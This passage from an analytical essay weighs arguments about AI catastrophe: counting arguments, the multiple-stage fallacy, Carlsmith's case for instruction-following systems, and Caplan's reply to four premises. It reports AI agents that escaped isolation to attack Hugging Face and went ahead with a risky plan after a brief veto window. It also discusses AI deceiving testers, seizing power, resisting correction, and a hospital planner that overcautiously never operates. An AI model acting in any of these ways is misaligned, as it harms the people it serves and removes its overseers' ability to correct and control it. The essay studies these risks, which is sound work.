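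Over 90% of the agents already on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, so by the same formula their incoherence was below 10%. But the measure requires separate attempts, and these agents were reading each other's messages. Their conduct was still disorganized in many ways. They announced nonexistent patterns in the system's resets, crashed their own runs, and overwrote one another's work. One agent invited the others to veto a risky plan, waited about 40 seconds, and went ahead because nobody had replied.

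## How close to inevitable the outcomes are

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were too disorganised to resemble an unstoppable machine, but we can't judge from one incident how likely a worse one is. The writers who came up with the three scenarios were mostly more careful than the retellings, which often present them as forecasts of what AI will do. Some said only that such a disaster could happen, and others that it was the default, meaning it will happen unless somebody takes the right steps to prevent it.

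### What each writer claimed

Omohundro writes that his chess robot "will" resist being switched off, but only "without special precautions". He calls the robot dangerous "unless it is designed very carefully" and ends the paper by discussing how to design technology that leads to a good future. In 2016, he recalled expecting audiences to agree that this was a problem and start working out how to build safe systems, but some people stood up and screamed at him instead.

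In the conference version of his paper, Loosemore says Omohundro has a "conviction about its inevitability". In the IEET version, he reverses Omohundro's condition, so that every AI goes wrong "no matter how well it is designed". A 2018 critique, Responsible Intelligent Systems, also drops the condition. It retells the argument as a claim that a goal-seeking system's goals will "always justify the means", and that people should therefore fear even simple chess programs.

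The other writers' wording varies more:

| Writer | Wording | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2012 | The computer "might consign us all" to the drip | A possibility |
| Marcus, 2012 | "Almost any easy solution" ends like the Sorcerer's Apprentice | A strong generalisation, but only about easy solutions |
| Muehlhauser, 2013 | A benevolent machine "could easily go awry" and "might find it easier" to rewire people | A possibility, and not a remote one |
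| Yudkowsky, 2008 | The machine "may be able to" tile the galaxy, and "produces catastrophic results" | A possibility that turns into a statement of fact |
| Yudkowsky, 2011 | Filling the galaxy with smiling faces is "the end result of such a utility function" | Certainty about what follows from the goal |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" | Certainty, on one condition |

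None of these passages says "likely". Bostrom's convergence thesis does, but about the pursuit of instrumental goals and not about catastrophe.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "will". Someone can be confident that a glass will break if you drop it without predicting that you will drop it. Yudkowsky's 2011 statement is similarly conditional. It describes what a powerful machine with a certain goal would do, not how likely anyone is to build one. "By default" is also weaker than it sounds, because it describes what happens unless someone prevents it, as a garden fills with weeds unless someone tends it well.

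Still, a condition is reassuring only if somebody can meet it, and Omohundro expected several obvious precautions to fail. If nobody knows of one that works, "will, unless" amounts to "will". Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, reads the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book as a claim about superintelligence built with modern methods, and describes his side as predicting "conditional doom, but also conditional hope". He also thinks that a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares has made a mistake, because one short book shouldn't make anybody so confident about a controversial subject.

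### Why disaster might be the default

One reason is that there seem to be far more dangerous goals than safe ones. *Counting arguments in AI safety* sets out the reasoning: a superintelligent AI will have one of a vast number of possible goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with our survival. Unless we have a good reason to think that training favours those safe goals, we should expect the AI to end up with a dangerous one.

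In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope apply the same reasoning to a network that learns to add. There are 100 million pairs of whole numbers below 10,000, and 19,999 possible sums. In the experiment they cite, researchers trained a network on 992 of these addition problems. The number of rules that fit all 992 has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of those rules give wrong answers to the other problems. The network still learns to add, though anyone who counted rules would expect it to fail on new problems.

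They argue that the mistake is treating all the possibilities as equally likely. This works for dice because people make dice so that each side is equally likely to come up. Elsewhere the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities, and if we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", everything has a 50% chance. They also doubt that a trained network has a separate slot for its goal that training could fill with almost anything. In their view, a system's goal is mostly a convenient description of how it behaves.

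The example of addition refutes the bare count, including the version in which a million labelled faces leave the question open. It doesn't show that a network will behave well when something searches for its mistakes, as researchers did when they found patterns of static that a network labelled as a cheetah. One of Belrose and Pope's own examples illustrates this. A hospital program generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, Belrose and Pope expect it to tell the staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate, rather than to pick blackmail or hacking. That is a good reason to doubt that the program would plot against anyone, but its patients would still go without surgery. This is the same kind of failure as the Dopamine Drip, in a much less powerful machine.

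The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more direct reason to think training favours the safe corner. In an essay responding to Yudkowsky and Soares, he points out that language models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean from human text before developers start to shape their behaviour. Our ancestors had no concept of reproductive fitness, so natural selection couldn't aim their desires at it in this way. A model can understand honesty without caring about it, but Carlsmith thinks the early understanding makes human concepts more likely to shape its later behaviour.

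Bensinger gave another reason for pessimism in his essay on the genie. He argued that intelligence helps with nearly every goal, while friendliness helps with almost none, so people who want a machine for some other purpose will work on its intelligence first. But a machine that ignores its users is hard to sell. Carlsmith argues that the commercial incentive is mostly to build systems that follow instructions safely, even when the instructions concern results years away. This is a fair objection, though customers reward only the obedience they can see, and the flattering version of GPT-4o did well with users who tried it.

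Bensinger and Yudkowsky also argued that a machine optimising hard for slightly wrong values would produce a world that people would consider worthless, about as bad as if its values were very wrong. Carlsmith accepts this for what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign AI, one that pursues its own long-term aims without accepting correction. He thinks even a sovereign with perfect values would probably take over, since it could do more good that way. But he doesn't think developers should try to build one. He wants systems that follow instructions and reject any chance to seize power, and he argues that these can tolerate a good deal of error.

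Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. If honesty keeps the first AI from lying to gain power, schmonesty may do the same for the second, as long as the two concepts agree in the situations that actually arise. Two people may both be trustworthy even if they disagree about what counts as honest in far-fetched cases. Carlsmith compares this with recognising cats in photographs, which takes a less exact concept of a cat than producing the most catlike picture possible. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest action.

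This works less well if the system treats the rule as an obstacle. If it keeps revising a dishonest plan until a version passes, it may find one that wrongly counts as honest under its flawed concept of honesty, just as a wide search finds the harmful plans that a judging model overrates. Carlsmith considers this one of the two biggest problems for his proposal. The other is giving the rule enough weight that the system won't break it when the stakes are high, but not so much that the system is too cautious to be useful.

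Still, while the pessimists have argued that slightly wrong values lead to a worthless future, he knows of no similar argument that slightly wrong rules, which worked in every test, would probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power. Yudkowsky also relies less on the argument about slightly wrong values than he once did. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says he doesn't press it very hard in his book because current methods are too poor to get an AI's values that close to right.

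The last reason is that developers may get only one try, because the machine may be able to stop anybody from correcting it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a superintelligence would constantly be in situations unlike its training, because it would have so many more options. Carlsmith replies that the step from safe situations to dangerous ones needn't be so large. Developers could make a model more intelligent while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then train and test it at that level before giving it wider access. They could also limit its opportunities afterwards, so that the risk of trying to seize power would give it a reason not to. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence for both sides, since agents that were supposed to be isolated got out, but people could still investigate and correct the problem.

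Carlsmith worries about systems that behave well in tests to mislead their testers. He also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human machines with strange motives to turn down chances to gain power. He hopes that systems of intermediate ability, about as obedient as today's chatbots, will help researchers find a better method before anyone has to take that risk. He wrote the essay shortly before starting a job at Anthropic and said he was speaking only for himself.

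### Are the scenarios only illustrations?

In a 2015 discussion of Loosemore's essay, a commenter told him that attacking particular scenarios didn't help, because they were "merely illustrative". Engineers can probably prevent any failure described to them, the commenter argued, but there will be many more, and nobody can find them all by imagining exotic disasters.

Simple arithmetic supports this. If ten independent routes to disaster each have a 10% chance of leading there, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Completely blocking one route reduces this only to about 61%.

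Loosemore regarded this kind of defence as a bait-and-switch. People had told him that a machine could turn out disastrously even if its programmers did their best to make it friendly. Once he had proposed a fix, he said, they couldn't object that the programmers might not use it. The commenter answered that Yudkowsky had called the problem hard, never unsolvable, and feared that somebody would build AI before solving it.

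Loosemore's complaint is fair to the passage he quotes from MIRI's FAQ, which is about a machine "successfully designed" to be benevolent, but not to Omohundro, who was writing about machines built without precautions. Programmers can also do their best and still miss a fix that somebody thinks of later. For example, if Hibbard's readers had built his machine in 2001, they wouldn't have had his 2004 revision.

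Loosemore also said that one design change would prevent all the scenarios, so he wasn't blocking them one at a time. He argued that they all required a machine that couldn't use a mass of background knowledge to judge its plans. If he was right, the ten routes aren't independent. If they all depend on the same flaw, and that flaw has a 10% chance of occurring, the total risk is 10%. His critics could reasonably doubt his claim, since nobody had built his proposed design.

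Another participant thought that if the danger is extinction and nobody can foresee all the ways it might happen, the illustration defence leads logically to stopping AI research, which MIRI wasn't asking for. MIRI has since moved much closer to that conclusion. Harms writes that its greatest hope is a global ban that slows progress long enough for safety research to catch up.

### Caplan's answer to the four premises

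In 2016, Yudkowsky listed four statements and asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of them he denied. Caplan replied to each in turn:

- **Orthogonality:** he agreed that AI systems aren't automatically nice, but found the rest of the statement too full of jargon to judge.
- **Instrumental convergence:** he agreed, without adding anything.
- **Rapid gains in capability, or very large differences in it:** he disagreed "at least in spirit". Yudkowsky had said only that this was possible, and Caplan wanted a probability and a time frame.
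- **The conclusion that unfriendly AI is a critical problem:** he disagreed, calling "not automatically nice" a "flimsy reason to worry", since no creature or group is automatically nice.

Caplan thought the conclusion needed a stronger premise, that AI systems have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found this plausible only because governments would build such systems on purpose, and the prospect worried him no more than un-nice governments already did.

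Caplan was right about the wording, since even a machine that turns out well 999 times in 1,000 isn't automatically nice. But one of his readers noticed that he had accepted instrumental convergence, which seems to imply that people could easily build a dangerous machine by accident. Caplan could answer that this depends on how often developers produce a machine with a goal like making paperclips, but he would then need a reason to think they rarely do.

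Yudkowsky accepted that only probabilities matter. He wouldn't name a year for human-level AI, though he said his own plans suggested a horizon of 8 to 40 years. He expected the world to end before an AI could pass as human in an unrestricted one-hour conversation that can test any human ability. If one did pass and life was still going on as usual two years later, he said he would be "pretty shocked". *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a later critique of his book with Soares, argues that they offer no theory that data could refute. Events could refute at least this forecast, although people would probably argue over whether a particular model had passed.

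### Multiplying the premises

Another of Caplan's readers gave each of the four statements a 50% chance and multiplied them to get about 6%. He concluded that we probably have nothing to worry about.

The five premises that the scenarios share can be treated the same way. Small disagreements about each premise can lead to a large disagreement about whether all five are true. If the premises are independent and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8^5, or about 33%. At 95% each, it is about 77%.

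A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog made a more careful estimate in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which Harms reproduces. He gave the probability that the danger would end at each of five stages, assuming that it had survived the ones before:

| Stage | Chance that the danger ends here | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| We never build superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
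| More sophisticated methods make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| People notice a near miss and shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The machines are unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

He didn't find 2.6% reassuring. He estimated that a reader is much more likely to die from a misaligned superintelligence killing everybody than from a car accident.

Yudkowsky calls the error he sees in calculations like this the multiple-stage fallacy. Harms explains that people who commit it don't revise their later estimates enough after assuming the earlier stages went badly, and overlook other ways of reaching the same result. They also tend to give every stage a middling probability, so a long enough list can make anything look unlikely. Caplan's reader, who gives each of four stages an even chance, is a good example of this last mistake.

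The first mistake can make a large difference. If ordinary training has failed to make the machines safe, that is evidence that the problem is hard, so more sophisticated methods are also more likely to fail. Lowering their chance of success from 70% to 30% raises the final risk from 2.6% to about 6%. Bentham's Bulldog says he had already allowed for this, but Harms doubts that he allowed enough. Bentham's Bulldog put the risk from another route, people misusing AI, at 8%, about three times his figure for misalignment.

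Naming the fallacy doesn't give us a better estimate, however. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people also make the opposite mistake, by forgetting to multiply when an argument needs several things to be true. Harms shows how easily multiplying probabilities can produce a high risk, using a calculation he doesn't believe either. If humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and somebody gives each year a modest-sounding 99% chance of survival, the chance that AI kills everyone comes to 63%.

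Whether the premises are independent matters even more than the probability assigned to each. If five premises each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true can be anywhere from 0, if in every case exactly one is false, to 80%, if they are always true or false together. Some of the five probably tend to be true together, since a more capable machine is likely to have both a wider search and more power. Others may make each other less likely, because developers who notice a large gap between a machine's goal and what they wanted have more reason to revise the goal.

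The ten routes to disaster have the same problem. At 10% each, the chance that at least one leads to disaster could be anything from 10%, if they always occur together, to 100%, if exactly one always occurs. A pessimist can also raise the total by making the list longer, just as an optimist can lower the product by adding stages. Thirty independent routes at 10% each give a 96% chance of disaster. But many routes on such a list would need the machine to have the same abilities and its makers to miss the same warnings, so they are unlikely to be independent.
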